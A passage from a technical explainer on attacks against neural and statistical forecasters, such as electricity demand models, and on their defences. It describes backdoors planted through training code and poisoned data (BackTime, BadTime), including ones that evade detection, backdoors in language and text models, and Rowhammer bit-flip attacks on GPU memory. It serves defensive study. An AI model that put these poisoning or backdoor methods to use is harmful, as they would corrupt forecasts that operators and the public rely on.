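Better tests might still miss the attack. The code can stay inactive until the loss falls below a threshold, because the model can learn a simple hidden task near the end of training. A short test on an untrained model would then finish before the malicious code activated. The operator's accuracy check would probably miss it too, because the historical data it uses are unlikely to contain the trigger.

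The attack slows training and uses more memory because the model has to process the extra examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced this overhead by attacking only 10% of the batches and replacing half the examples in each. They argue that most users would not notice the remaining overhead, because training time and memory use vary so much with hardware and settings. A utility that retrains the same demand model on the same machine every month is better able to notice it, because it can compare each run with the last.

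### What the experiments found

These results are for models that the researchers fine-tuned or trained with the malicious loss. Each pair of figures compares a clean model with a backdoored one.

| Main task | Trigger | Hidden task | Main accuracy | Hidden-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects | 9-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
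| Recognise objects | A toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Count faces | One pixel | Identify a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge film reviews | A director's name | Always answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

Accuracy on the main task never fell by more than half a percentage point, which an operator could easily put down to chance. The film-review case is the most relevant to forecasting because the attacker did not have to alter any input after training. Anybody who mentioned the director Ed Wood in a review activated the backdoor. An event that happens by itself, such as a heatwave over a holiday weekend, could similarly trigger a backdoor in a demand forecaster, and the attacker would need no access to the weather feed. Such a trigger has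 to be rare, since the model cannot give both the right and the wrong answer in the same situation, but operators also have the fewest past cases to test against when the weather is rare.

All six experiments used image or text models that choose from a list of labels, whereas a forecaster outputs a quantity. The combined loss does not depend on labels, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov include mean squared error, a standard loss for numerical predictions, among the losses it could use. The method should therefore work on a neural forecaster, but the experiments did not measure how large an error it could hide in a forecast or how much it would reduce the forecaster's ordinary accuracy.

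The attack also evaded all three kinds of defence that the researchers tried. They added an evasion term to defeat two detection programs. One searches for a small change to the input that always produces the same label, and the other looks for the part of an image that the model relies on. Both programs would need redesigning for a forecaster, which has no labels and usually no images. The third defence limits the influence of unusual training examples. The attack defeated it without an evasion term, because the malicious code adds the hidden task's loss to every batch, so the hidden task is not unusual. Across the three tests, accuracy on the main task fell by at most 0.9 percentage points, and the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time.

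### Checking the calculation itself

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence that checks the training calculation instead of the finished model. PyTorch keeps a computational graph, a record of the operations that led from the inputs to the loss. When malicious code runs the model a second time on altered examples, it adds an extra branch to this graph. An expert would inspect the correct graph once and sign it. The training program would then compare its own graph with the signed one at every step, because the attack can work even if it acts in only some of the steps.

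This defense works only if the attacker controls nothing except the loss code. Attackers had more control in the compromises of 2026. A malicious package like Lightning's could alter the weights directly or switch off the comparison. The researchers also urge developers to review every change to their code. That would help against a malicious contributor, but in the elementary-data attack the forged change never appeared in the main branch, so reviewing that branch would not have revealed it.

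### Changing weights after training

A finished model is easier to corrupt if the attacker can reach it. Malware with write access to the example utility's model file can change the slope from 20 to 10, or to any other value the attacker chooses. Code running inside the serving program can make the same change to the copy in memory. Malware could also hide stolen data in the model's weights.

An attacker without that access may still be able to flip single bits in memory, and the effect depends heavily on which bit. Many neural networks store each weight in 16 bits. In the common half-precision format, the first bit gives the sign s, the next five give an exponent e between 0 and 31, and the last ten give a fraction f between 0 and 1,023. For ordinary values, the number is

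(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1,024)

Half-precision format stores a number's exponent plus 15, so a weight of 0.5, or 2^(−1), has a stored exponent of 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. A demand forecaster with such a weight would probably produce an absurd forecast, and staff would notice.

The utility's slope of 20 is 2^4 × 1.25, so its stored exponent is 19, or 10011. The same flip changes the exponent to 00011, which is 3, and the slope becomes 2^(−12) × 1.25, or about 0.0003. The forecast at 30 °C falls from 1,240 MW to about 1,000 MW, which would not look wrong because it is a normal level of demand for this utility.

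The two results differ because the top exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it multiplies or divides the number by 2^16, which is 65,536. A number smaller than 2 has a 0 there and grows, while a number of 2 or more has a 1 and shrinks. Flips elsewhere in the slope have milder effects:

| Bit flipped in the slope of 20 | New slope | Forecast at 30 °C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1,240 MW |
| Sign | −20 | 760 MW |
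| Top exponent bit | 0.0003 | 1,000 MW |
| Lowest exponent bit | 10 | 1,120 MW |
| Top fraction bit | 28 | 1,336 MW |
| Lowest fraction bit | 20.016 | 1,240 MW |

At 10 °C, every row of this table would give the correct forecast of 1,000 MW. The slope affects the forecast only above 18 °C, so a flip in January could go unnoticed until the first hot day.

The attack in the example would be harder to carry out against most real forecasting models. Developers of neural networks usually rescale their data so that the weights stay small, and flipping the top exponent bit of a small weight makes it enormous. An attacker would be more likely to produce a subtle error by flipping a lower bit, or a bit in one of the large constants that convert the network's output back into megawatts.

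### Finding the bits that matter

Flipping a random bit in a model's weights usually does little. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (Levy, Benedek and Sharif, 2024) reports tests on two networks that recognise handwritten digits, with weights stored in 32 bits. Flipping one randomly chosen top bit had almost no effect on average, but one well-chosen flip destroyed 82 to 88% of the original accuracy.

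A short calculation estimates which bit flips would do the most damage. A flip in the exponent changes a weight w in proportion to its size, and the gradient ∂L/∂w measures how strongly the loss L responds to a change in w, so the damage should be greatest where the product w × ∂L/∂w is largest. The attacker can compute this product for every weight with one forward and backward pass through the model on 128 examples. This requires a copy of the weights, which is easy to get for a published model such as AIFS but much harder for a utility's private one.

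A simple defence is to raise an alarm when a weight falls outside its normal range. Levy and colleagues also tested an attack that this check would not detect, because it used only flips that kept each weight within the model's original range. A single flip of this kind had no effect, but 70 of them removed about 85% of the accuracy of both networks.

An attacker of an electricity forecaster would probably prefer errors on chosen days to a general collapse. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) attempted a similarly targeted attack on language models. Their search picks one bit at a time, favouring flips that push the model towards a false answer to a chosen question and penalising those that harm its performance on unrelated text. They report success with fewer than 50 flips and little damage to other answers. They also point out that an attacker usually needs more flips when a model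 stores its weights as 8-bit whole numbers, because no flip can take a stored value outside the range −128 to 127.

These studies did not depend much on whether real hardware would flip the chosen bits. Getting hardware to do so is the difficult part, and until 2025 researchers had shown it mainly on the memory of ordinary processors.

### GPUHammer

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. Every time a program reads from a row, it slightly disturbs the rows beside it. The chip restores the charges many times a second, but a program that reads one row thousands of times between restorations can drain a nearby cell far enough to flip its bit. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let a program alter memory it has no permission to use.

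Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to carry out this attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. They tested an RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, an A100 server card and a laptop RTX 3080. On each card they attacked four banks (sections of the memory), which took about 30 hours per bank.

The A6000's memory has a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours. The researchers worked out that this defence could track only 16 rows per bank, so they spread their reads over as many as 24. They found that flipping a bit took at least 12,300 reads of a row within one 23-millisecond refresh period. The attack flipped eight bits on the A6000 and none on the other two cards.

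An attacker who wants to use a bit flip has to get the victim's weights into the faulty cell. GPUHammer assumes that attacker and victim take turns on the same card, as customers of some cloud services do, and that both use a popular memory manager that immediately reassigns released memory to the next program that requests it. The attacker takes the block containing the faulty cell and releases it just before the victim loads a model.

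The researchers tested the attack on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. For each bit flip, they made 50 attempts per model, shifting the weights a little each time, and reported the most damaging result. Two of the four flips hit the top exponent bit and cut average accuracy from 71.3% to about 0.1%. The other two hit the fraction and changed the average by 0.02 percentage points. Reporting the worst of 50 attempts makes the attack look stronger than a single attempt would be, but eight attempts were enough, on average, to remove over 99% of the accuracy. Models with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged because none of the known flips matched their top exponent bit.

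The damaging flips all turned a 0 into a 1, the kind of change that turns 0.5 into 32,768. None of the eight flips could have caused the quiet failure in the example, where the slope fell from 20 to 0.0003. That failure requires a 1 to become a 0, and the only two flips that did this were in the wrong position within the byte. On this evidence, a forecaster hit by GPUHammer would most likely have produced nonsense, which a simple limit on plausible demand would catch.

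### GPUBreach

A year later, the same research group removed most of these restrictions. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also attacks an A6000, but targets the card's page tables, which determine which parts of memory each program may use. The attacking program flips a bit in its own page table so that one entry points to another page table. By editing that second table, the program can read and write all of the card's memory. The attacker no longer depends on which cells are faulty and could set a forecaster's slope to 10 directly.

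Lin and colleagues attacked a subtler target, a library called cuBLAS. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers, and cuBLAS does much of this work on NVIDIA cards. Its code contained 5,436 branch instructions, the points where a program can take different paths. The researchers first disabled branches at random for 24 hours and found nothing useful. They then disabled whole sections of the code to see which ones affected the results. In under two hours, they narrowed the search to 25 branches and found one that ruined the model's output without crashing it.

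With that branch disabled, the accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Their running time changed by less than 7%, and they still returned valid labels. The weights were untouched, so checking them would not have detected the tampering. The researchers also say that users cannot inspect the code once it is on the card. Forecasting models that use the same library could be exposed to the same kind of tampering, although they may call different parts of cuBLAS. An attacker who wanted believable forecasts would also have to find a branch that caused only small errors when disabled.

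GPUBreach also gave the attacker full control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU enabled. The IOMMU is a hardware feature that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. Two other groups published similar attacks at about the same time. Schneier reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that one of these attacks, GeForge, flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, so the problem is not confined to workstation cards.

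### Error-correcting memory

GPUHammer and GPUBreach both assumed that the graphics card's error-correcting memory (ECC) was switched off. ECC stores extra check bits that let the card repair small errors. On the A6000, it takes up about 6% of the memory and, in the GPUHammer tests, slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. GPUBreach found two cloud companies that rented out affected cards with ECC off by default. NVIDIA recommends turning ECC on as the main protection against Rowhammer.

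By September 2026 that advice was no longer sufficient for some cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) read the rows next to their target far more often than the decoy rows that distract the built-in defence. With ECC off, this caused about 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With that many flips, some fall too close together for ECC to handle.

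The A6000 appears to keep one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, enough to hold eight 16-bit weights. If one bit flips, the card uses the check byte to find and correct it. If two flip, the card detects the error but can't locate it, so it stops every program running on it. Three flips can produce the same check result as a single flip elsewhere, in which case the card changes a fourth bit that was correct and programs keep running.

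When the researchers attacked four banks of an A6000 with ECC on, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. For someone trying to corrupt a forecast directly, those are poor odds. Nearly every success would crash the forecaster instead of changing its output, and a utility would know that it had no forecast. (An attacker who only wanted to stop the service would be satisfied, since the card failed about once an hour and a cloud machine can take 20 minutes to recover.)

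ECC is weaker against an attack on the page tables. Programs could keep using damaged data for up to 10 milliseconds after the card detected an error. Lin and colleagues took control of the host computer within that window when the IOMMU was off. They also took control with the IOMMU on, using the one undetected error. The attack took about four days to prepare and under two minutes to carry out.

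ECC is still worth having because it blocks the earlier attacks and makes this one slower and easier to detect. Administrators can watch the card's count of corrected errors for a sudden rise, though the researchers found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. They saw no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on cards with two other types of memory. Manufacturers would have to provide stronger error correction or better tracking of heavily used memory rows.

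### Which forecasters are exposed

Rowhammer matters most to an operator who rents time on a shared graphics card, where a stranger can legitimately run programs alongside the forecasting program. If the operator owns the machine and nobody else uses it, an attacker must first get code onto it, for instance through a malicious package. Code that arrives inside the forecasting program can usually change the weights without Rowhammer. Rowhammer would still be useful to malware confined to an account with few permissions, since GPUBreach and GPUThor both used it to gain full control from such an account.

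The bit-flip experiments, like those on blind backdoors, tested image classifiers or language models. A forecasting model stores its weights in the same formats and runs on the same hardware, so a flip would change its weights in the same way. The effect on its forecasts is harder to predict from these experiments. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so a small change often makes no difference, whereas almost any change to a forecasting model's weights moves its output a little. Small errors may therefore be easier to cause in a forecasting model, but staff may spot large ones more easily because they know roughly what tomorrow's demand should be.

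### Checking weights on disk and in memory

Operators usually check a model by comparing its file's hash with a recorded one each time the serving program loads the file. This catches edits made after the hash was recorded, as long as the attacker cannot also change the recorded hash. It does not catch a blind backdoor, which is already in the model when the operator records the hash.

A check at load time also cannot detect later changes. After the serving program copies the weights into memory, a bit flip there affects only that copy. The slope in memory could be 0.0003 while the file still contains 20, and the operator could check the file every hour without finding a problem. Restarting the program would reload the correct value and erase the evidence.

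The remedy is to check the copy in memory as well. A forecaster's weights should not change between rounds of training, so the serving program can compare them exactly with the recorded version and treat any difference as a fault. This would catch the flips that Levy and colleagues kept within the normal range. GPUHammer lists checksums (short values calculated from the weights, much like hashes) among the defences others have proposed, and GPUBreach acknowledges that integrity checks can easily detect altered weights.

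A flip can still occur between the check and the forecast. Many forecasting programs can narrow this gap more easily than other machine-learning services because they run on a schedule. A program that runs only a few times a day can restart each time, load a verified file, make the forecast and check the weights again before releasing the result. Restarting would also make a GPUBreach-style attack on library code harder, because the GPUBreach experiment assumed a victim program that stayed on the card for a long time.

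Checking the weights will not reveal altered library code, so the operator also needs to test the model's output. The operator can save a few inputs with the outputs the model gave when it was known to be sound, then rerun them before each forecast and compare the results. For the example utility, 30 °C should return 1,240 MW. The choice of inputs matters, because a test at 10 °C would return the correct 1,000 MW even if the slope had become zero. Repeating the calculation on a second machine with a different type of processor is a stronger test. It would expose tampering on the first machine even if the attacker fully controlled that machine and had altered its checks, but it would miss a backdoor because both machines would be running the same corrupted model.

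## Poisoned historical data and hidden triggers

An attacker can corrupt a forecaster by altering the historical records it learns from, without touching its code or weights. The training program still runs as its developers wrote it, so checks on the code and weights find nothing wrong. The simplest form of poisoning makes past demand look lower or higher than it was.

### Lowering past demand

Suppose an attacker who can edit the example utility's archive picks a random quarter of the records from hours above 18 °C and lowers the weather-dependent part of demand in each by 20%. A genuine record at 30 °C shows 1,240 MW, of which 240 MW depends on the weather, so the altered record shows 1,192 MW. The 48 MW difference is smaller than the sound model's 60 MW error for one of the three hours in the accuracy check, so the record would not stand out.

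Assume the utility keeps the base at 1,000 MW and fits the slope by least squares, the usual regression method, which minimises the average squared error. Three quarters of the hot-hour records imply a slope of 20 and one quarter imply 16, so the fitted slope is about 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 16 = 19. The forecast at 30 °C is then 1,228 MW, which is 12 MW too low. Tests on past data might not reveal the shortfall, because the test records come from the same archive.

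The attacker can do more harm with the same number of edits by choosing which records to alter. In this fit, a record's influence on the slope grows with the square of its distance above 18 °C, so a record at 30 °C has 36 times as much influence as one at 20 °C. If the archive holds equally many records at each whole degree from 19 to 30 °C, altering only the hottest quarter lowers the slope to about 17.8. The forecast at 30 °C is then 27 MW too low.

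The utility would have resisted both attacks by minimising the average absolute error, the loss used in the earlier examples. A least-squares fit averages the two groups of records, whereas an absolute-error fit follows whichever group carries more weight. If the genuine records lay exactly on the line, the slope would stay at 20. But this protection can fail suddenly once the altered records carry more than half the weight. Altering the hottest third of the records would be enough to drop the slope to 16, leaving the forecast 48 MW short. Real records scatter around the line, so the change would be more gradual.

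### Tests on load-forecasting models

Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) made the first systematic comparison of how forecasting models cope with this kind of tampering, in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*. They took public data from a 2012 forecasting competition and multiplied past load (the industry's word for demand) by random factors drawn from a normal or a uniform distribution. They then trained four kinds of model on the altered history and compared the models' forecasts for the following year.

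Support vector regression was the most robust. This method ignores any error smaller than a set tolerance and counts only the excess above it, so a few badly wrong records have limited influence. Multiple linear regression was a close second, ahead of neural networks. Fuzzy interaction regression, whose coefficients are ranges instead of single numbers, was the least robust. More importantly, all four models stopped giving satisfactory forecasts once the attacks became large.

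In 2019, Luo and others then tried two kinds of regression that were more robust. One minimised absolute error, and the other fitted the data repeatedly, each time giving less weight to the records with the largest errors. Both improved on the original four models, but *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2022) reports that neither was accurate under large attacks, especially when the attacker had altered more than 40% of the data.

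Their 2022 model combines support vector regression with a weight for each record. It first fits a line by absolute error and measures how far each record lies from it. Call that distance γ_i, and let γ be the median distance. The weight is

β_i = e^(−u_i), with u_i = |γ_i − γ| / MED

where MED is the median of all the values |γ_i − γ|. Take five records that lie 6, 8, 10, 13 and 48 MW from the line, the last of which an attacker has altered. The median distance is 10 and MED is 3. The altered record gets a weight of about 0.000003, so it has almost no effect on the final fit.

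The formula also lowers the weight of genuine records. The one at 13 MW gets a weight of 0.37, and the one at 6 MW gets only 0.26, even though it lies closest to the line. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some genuine records may receive low weights.

In tests on data from the 2012 competition and ISO New England, with attacks that raised or lowered most of the historical loads, the model was more accurate than both 2019 regressions. Those regressions are weak competitors, though, and the method still depends on its first line being roughly right. If an attacker lowered 60% of the example utility's hot-hour records by the same 20%, the first line would follow the altered records, and the weights would then suppress the genuine ones.

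A skilled attacker could probably do more damage than random multipliers do. Liang, He and Chen (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, searched for the most damaging changes to the same competition data with an outlier detector running. They derived a formula to estimate how each round of poisoning would change a linear regression, which let them try many changes without retraining. They then used the linear regression solution to build attacks on other models, including neural networks, and report that the poisoning worked despite the detector.

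### How BackTime plants a backdoor

Crude poisoning affects every hot-day forecast, so staff would eventually notice that their forecasts run low. A backdoor avoids this by leaving ordinary forecasts unchanged. The previous section described backdoors planted by malicious training code, but an attacker can also plant one through the training data. In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) believed they were the first to plant a backdoor this way in a model that forecasts several related series together, such as traffic flow at many points on a road network.

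The attacker in BackTime can edit the training data but does not control the training program or need to know which model the victim will use. The attacker chooses some of the series and a set of moments in the history. At each moment, the attacker edits the four readings before it to form the trigger and the seven readings after it to form the target pattern, which is the false forecast the model is meant to learn.

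The trigger and the target pattern are both offsets from the last untouched reading. Suppose demand stood at 1,200 MW. A trigger of +4, −6, +5 and −3 would change the next four readings to 1,204, 1,194, 1,205 and 1,197 MW. A target pattern that dips by up to 80 MW might then change the following seven to 1,180, 1,160, 1,140, 1,120, 1,140, 1,160 and 1,180 MW. A model trained on enough such pairs learns to forecast a dip after this kind of wobble. Later, the attacker writes only the wobble into the live readings, and the model forecasts the dip. A limit on the size of both edits keeps the altered history close to normal, so the attacker can't use this method to make the model forecast zero demand.

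Lin and colleagues trained a clean model on traffic data and sorted the moments in the data into ten groups by how badly the model forecast them. They then poisoned one group at a time with a simple fixed trigger. The backdoor worked best in the groups that the clean model forecast worst, presumably because the model had no reliable pattern there to conflict with the false one. BackTime therefore poisons the moments with the largest forecast errors.

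**Generating the trigger.** A small neural network produces a different trigger for each moment, using the readings just before the trigger and a map of which series tend to move together. The map helps because a trigger that works on one series is likely to work on similar ones. The network can't use later readings, because in a live attack they would not exist yet. In early trials it kept making its triggers larger, as large deviations are easier for a forecaster to learn. Lin and colleagues therefore passed its output through a function that keeps it within the size limit. They also penalised triggers whose offsets did not roughly cancel out, so that the triggers would look more like ordinary noise. The offsets in the demand example sum to exactly zero.

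**Optimising on two levels.** A good trigger is one that works on the trained model, but the trained model depends on the trigger in its training data. In simplified form, the attacker's problem is

minimise over g: average of β × L_atk(f(X_h; θ*), X_f)

where θ* minimises the average of L_cln(f(X_h; θ), X_f)

g is the trigger, f is the forecaster with weights θ, X_h is a stretch of poisoned history and X_f is what follows it in the poisoned data. The second line is the victim's ordinary training, with loss L_cln. The first line adjusts the trigger so that the resulting model forecasts the target pattern, and L_atk measures how far the forecast is from that pattern. The factor β gives more weight to examples that contain more of the target pattern and is zero unless the whole trigger is present.

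Retraining a forecaster after every small change to the trigger would take too long, so the attacker in BackTime uses their own stand-in model. The attacker first trains it briefly on clean data, then alternates between training it on the poisoned data and improving the trigger against it.

### What the BackTime experiments found

Lin and colleagues poisoned 3% of the time steps and 30% of the series in five public datasets. Three record traffic flow, one records weather, and one (ETTm1) records the load and oil temperature of an electricity transformer. Each model used the past 12 time steps to forecast the next 12. The table gives averages over three types of neural network, in each dataset's own units. A low figure in the last column means the attack succeeded.

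| Dataset | Ordinary error, clean model | Ordinary error, poisoned model | Distance from target pattern, clean model | Distance from target pattern, poisoned model with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
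| ETTm1 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

On PEMS03, the poisoned model forecast the attacker's pattern about as accurately as it ordinarily forecast real traffic. Ordinary forecasting error rose by 6% on that dataset and by 2% on PEMS08, and fell on the other three. The large fall on the weather data is probably due more to variation between training runs than to any benefit of poisoning.

How much the optimised trigger helped depended on the network. On PEMS03 with the FEDformer network, a fixed random trigger brought the forecast to within 15.70 of the pattern, and BackTime reduced the distance only to 14.05. With TimesNet, the random trigger brought the forecast no closer, while BackTime cut the distance from 28.63 to 20.83.

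The 3% figure understates the tampering because each poisoned moment involves 11 altered readings, four for the trigger and seven for the pattern. If the edits don't overlap, they change up to 33% of the readings in the chosen series, or about 10% of the whole dataset. Lin and colleagues found that the attack still worked at half the rate, which would be up to 5% of the dataset.

The BackTime paper also tested whether two anomaly detectors, GDN and USAD, could find the altered stretches. Their AUC scores were between 0.50 and 0.65. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random altered stretch as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. BackTime was easier to detect in a later test, with scores of 0.60 to 0.80 on three transformer datasets. Even then, at a setting that raised a false alarm on 5% of clean data, the detectors caught only about 5 to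 13% of the altered data.

### Longer forecasts

*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack from 12-step forecasts to forecasts of up to 720 steps, or 30 days with hourly data. A short trigger has little influence on a forecast that far ahead, and the poisoned examples are easily lost among thousands of clean ones.

BadTime deals with the first problem by changing where the trigger goes. BackTime always writes it into the last few readings of the series it targets. BadTime first estimates which series most influence the target, then splits the trigger among them. It also looks for the delay at which each series most closely relates to the target, and places each fragment that far ahead of the false pattern. Temperature, for instance, can affect electricity demand several hours later. The fragments start as copies of real data that came before patterns similar to the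 false one, which helps them look natural.

BadTime mixes two kinds of poisoned examples so that the model doesn't ignore them. In 30% of them, the true outcome already resembled the target pattern, and in the rest it was as different as possible, so only the trigger consistently predicts the pattern. The attack also computes separate losses for clean examples, the target series in poisoned examples, and the other series in those poisoned examples. This lets the attacker increase the weight on the backdoor, much as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's malicious code did.

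This last step requires more access than BackTime does. Xiang and colleagues assume the victim has sent its data to an outside training service that the attacker controls. The attacker can alter the data and the training procedure, but not the structure of the model, which the victim can inspect.

The researchers tried 42 combinations of seven datasets and six models, usually poisoning 10% of the training examples. The trigger always altered 14 readings in each of two series. On rescaled data, the average distance from the target pattern was 0.288, compared with 0.673 for BackTime on the same tasks. Ordinary error rose by 0.7% on average. The researchers report that the attack was still effective when they poisoned 1% of the examples.

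In 720-step forecasts on hourly transformer data, the distance was 0.505 for BadTime, 0.857 for BackTime and 0.960 for a clean model. The false pattern covered the first 396 hours. BackTime was at a disadvantage because it was designed for 12-step forecasts and does not assume that the attacker controls training. The results show that long forecasts are vulnerable to an attacker who runs the training, but not how well poisoned data alone would work.

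### Delayed effects

In BackTime, the false pattern begins immediately after the trigger, in every affected series at once. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. In its example, an attacker wants the forecast to go wrong for a main road at rush hour, for its side roads half an hour earlier, and for the streets around metro stations later in the evening.

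The TDBA method gives the trigger generator the intended starting point of the false pattern in each series. It represents this point as a smooth bump centred on the chosen step instead of a single mark, so the generator can learn from near misses. During optimisation, a separate penalty discourages changes to the parts of the forecast that the attacker wants to leave alone. Removing the position information increased the distance from the target pattern by 81 to 94%, which suggests that the trigger carries the timing.

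Liu and colleagues kept BackTime's poisoning rates of 3% and 30%, and assumed an attacker who can edit the training data but knows nothing about the victim's model. They tested two versions of the generator on five datasets:

| Dataset | BackTime | TDBA, network like BackTime's | TDBA, reversed forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 23.22 | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| PEMS03 | 22.04 | 17.21 | 19.72 |
| PEMS04 | 30.75 | 27.85 | 27.40 |
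| PEMS08 | 25.10 | 17.52 | 17.79 |
| ETTh1 (transformer) | 2.74 | 2.90 | 2.22 |

The figures are again distances from the target pattern. The gain was very large on the weather data and modest elsewhere, and on ETTh1 one version did worse than BackTime. The test also favoured TDBA because it required a different delay in each series, which BackTime can't produce.

The delays in the traffic experiments were much shorter than those in the rush-hour story. A seven-step pattern in a 12-step forecast can start at most five steps late. The traffic datasets have a reading every five minutes, so the longest delay was 25 minutes. On ETTh1, which has hourly readings, five steps are five hours. To make a traffic forecast go wrong hours later, an attacker would need a model that forecasts further ahead, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

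### Why defences built for classifiers transfer poorly

Researchers have developed many defences against backdoors in image classifiers. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 of them to forecasting, tested them against BackTime and simpler attacks, and found that most had little effect.

One reason is that the defences judge each training example as a whole, but an example for a forecaster contains many series, and the attacker may have altered only a few. If three series out of ten carry the trigger, the other seven look normal and dominate any overall score. Discarding the whole example also wastes the genuine data in those seven.

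Other defences track how quickly a model learns each example. In a classifier, poisoned images tend to stand out early in training because the link between the trigger and the false label is easy to learn. In a forecaster, however, the poisoned and clean examples reached similar losses within the first few passes through the data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two causes. First, a forecaster predicts a quantity, so it can get close to a poisoned answer gradually, whereas a label is either right or wrong. Second, the examples overlap. With 12 steps of input and 12 of output, a single reading appears in up to 24 examples, so one edit also affects examples that the attacker never targeted.

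Nguyen and colleagues left out defences that search for a trigger label by label, since these can't be applied to a forecaster.

Defences that retrain a suspect model did somewhat better, but they need data that the operator knows to be clean. When Xiang and colleagues retrained models containing the BadTime backdoor, using 5% of the original clean data removed between 18 and 52% of the backdoor's effect, and using half removed between 86 and 95%. However, an operator who retrains on half of the data has redone much of the training it paid someone else to do. Ordinary error stayed close to normal throughout, so an operator could not use it to tell whether the backdoor was gone.

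Three more defences inspect each live input for a trigger. The best had an average AUC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing. Nguyen and colleagues also object to the computing time. In the slowest case, the time for 200 forecasts rose from 2.5 to 278 seconds. This delay would matter little to a utility that forecasts demand twice a day, so the poor detection is the more serious problem.

### Training with TimeGuard

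Nguyen and colleagues propose TimeGuard, a defence that assesses each series in each example separately. It starts training on a small pool of data that it rates as reliable and gradually adds more, without needing any data known to be clean.

TimeGuard chooses the first pool with two tests. One trains a second model to reconstruct the past from the future. Poisoned stretches tend to be harder to reconstruct, because the attacker has edited the data so that the trigger leads to the pattern but has usually not arranged for the pattern to lead back to the trigger. The other test compares each stretch with its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours, giving most weight to the readings around the boundary between past and future, where BackTime puts its edits. TimeGuard prefers stretches that are unlike their neighbours, because a backdoor works best when the poisoned examples are very similar. Nguyen and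 colleagues support this claim with a proof for a simplified kind of forecaster.

TimeGuard uses two tests that each select 20% of the data, and its first training pool contains only the data that passes both. After ten passes of training, the pool starts to grow, until it holds half of the data. At each stage, TimeGuard considers the least repetitive stretches and adds those that the model already forecasts well. This excludes most of the poison, but it also keeps at least half of the data out of the pool at any given time.

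The table shows selected results against BackTime on PEMS03, averaged over three types of network. This time a high figure in the last column is good for the operator.

| Defence | Method | Ordinary error | Distance from target pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Spectral signatures | Filters examples before training | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Flags examples by their loss | 18.8 | 14.5 |
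| Fine-pruning | Removes idle parts of the network, then retrains on clean data | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| Proactive defensive backdoor | Plants a harmless backdoor to compete with the attacker's | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | Trains on reliable series | 18.0 | 39.3 |

Training with TimeGuard took 1.58 times as long as usual, but forecasting took no longer. When TimeGuard did not judge each series separately, the distance fell to 14.9, almost the same as with no defence. Nguyen and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew how TimeGuard worked and designed triggers to pass both tests. The distance was then 30.6 with TimeGuard and 15.3 without it, so the defence was weaker but still worked.

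The results were weaker on the electricity-transformer dataset ETTm1. TimeGuard increased the distance from 0.81 to only 1.44, about the same as the best existing defence, and ordinary error rose by 14%. The paper's headline claim that ordinary error stays within 5% therefore does not hold for every dataset. ETTm1 is also the most similar of the three datasets to an electricity demand record.

A forecast can be far from the attacker's pattern and still be wrong. Against a simple random trigger on PEMS03, TimeGuard produced a distance of 105, compared with the 36 that Lin and colleagues measured for clean models reading clean data. The two experiments used different sets of networks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the false readings still distorted the forecast. TimeGuard can stop the attacker from choosing the error, but an operator would also want to know how large the remaining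 error is.

### Writing both the history and the trigger

To use these backdoors, an attacker must alter the training history before the victim trains the model, then write the trigger into the live inputs after the victim deploys it.

The first part is easiest when the victim trains on somebody else's data. Liu and colleagues consider organisations that build private models from public or purchased datasets. An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset doesn't need to break into anything, but can't be sure who will use it. A utility's own demand archive is harder to reach, and an attacker using BackTime would have to rewrite a good part of it. In a year of hourly records, altering 11 readings at each of 3% of the moments (about 263) would change nearly 2,900 hours in every chosen series. A utility that compared its archive with an independent copy, such as billing records, could find changes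 on that scale without a special detector.

The attacker also has to alter the recorded outcomes that the model learns to predict. Many utilities buy weather data but measure demand themselves, so a compromised weather vendor could plant a trigger in the temperature records but could not insert the false demand figures that the model would have to associate with it.

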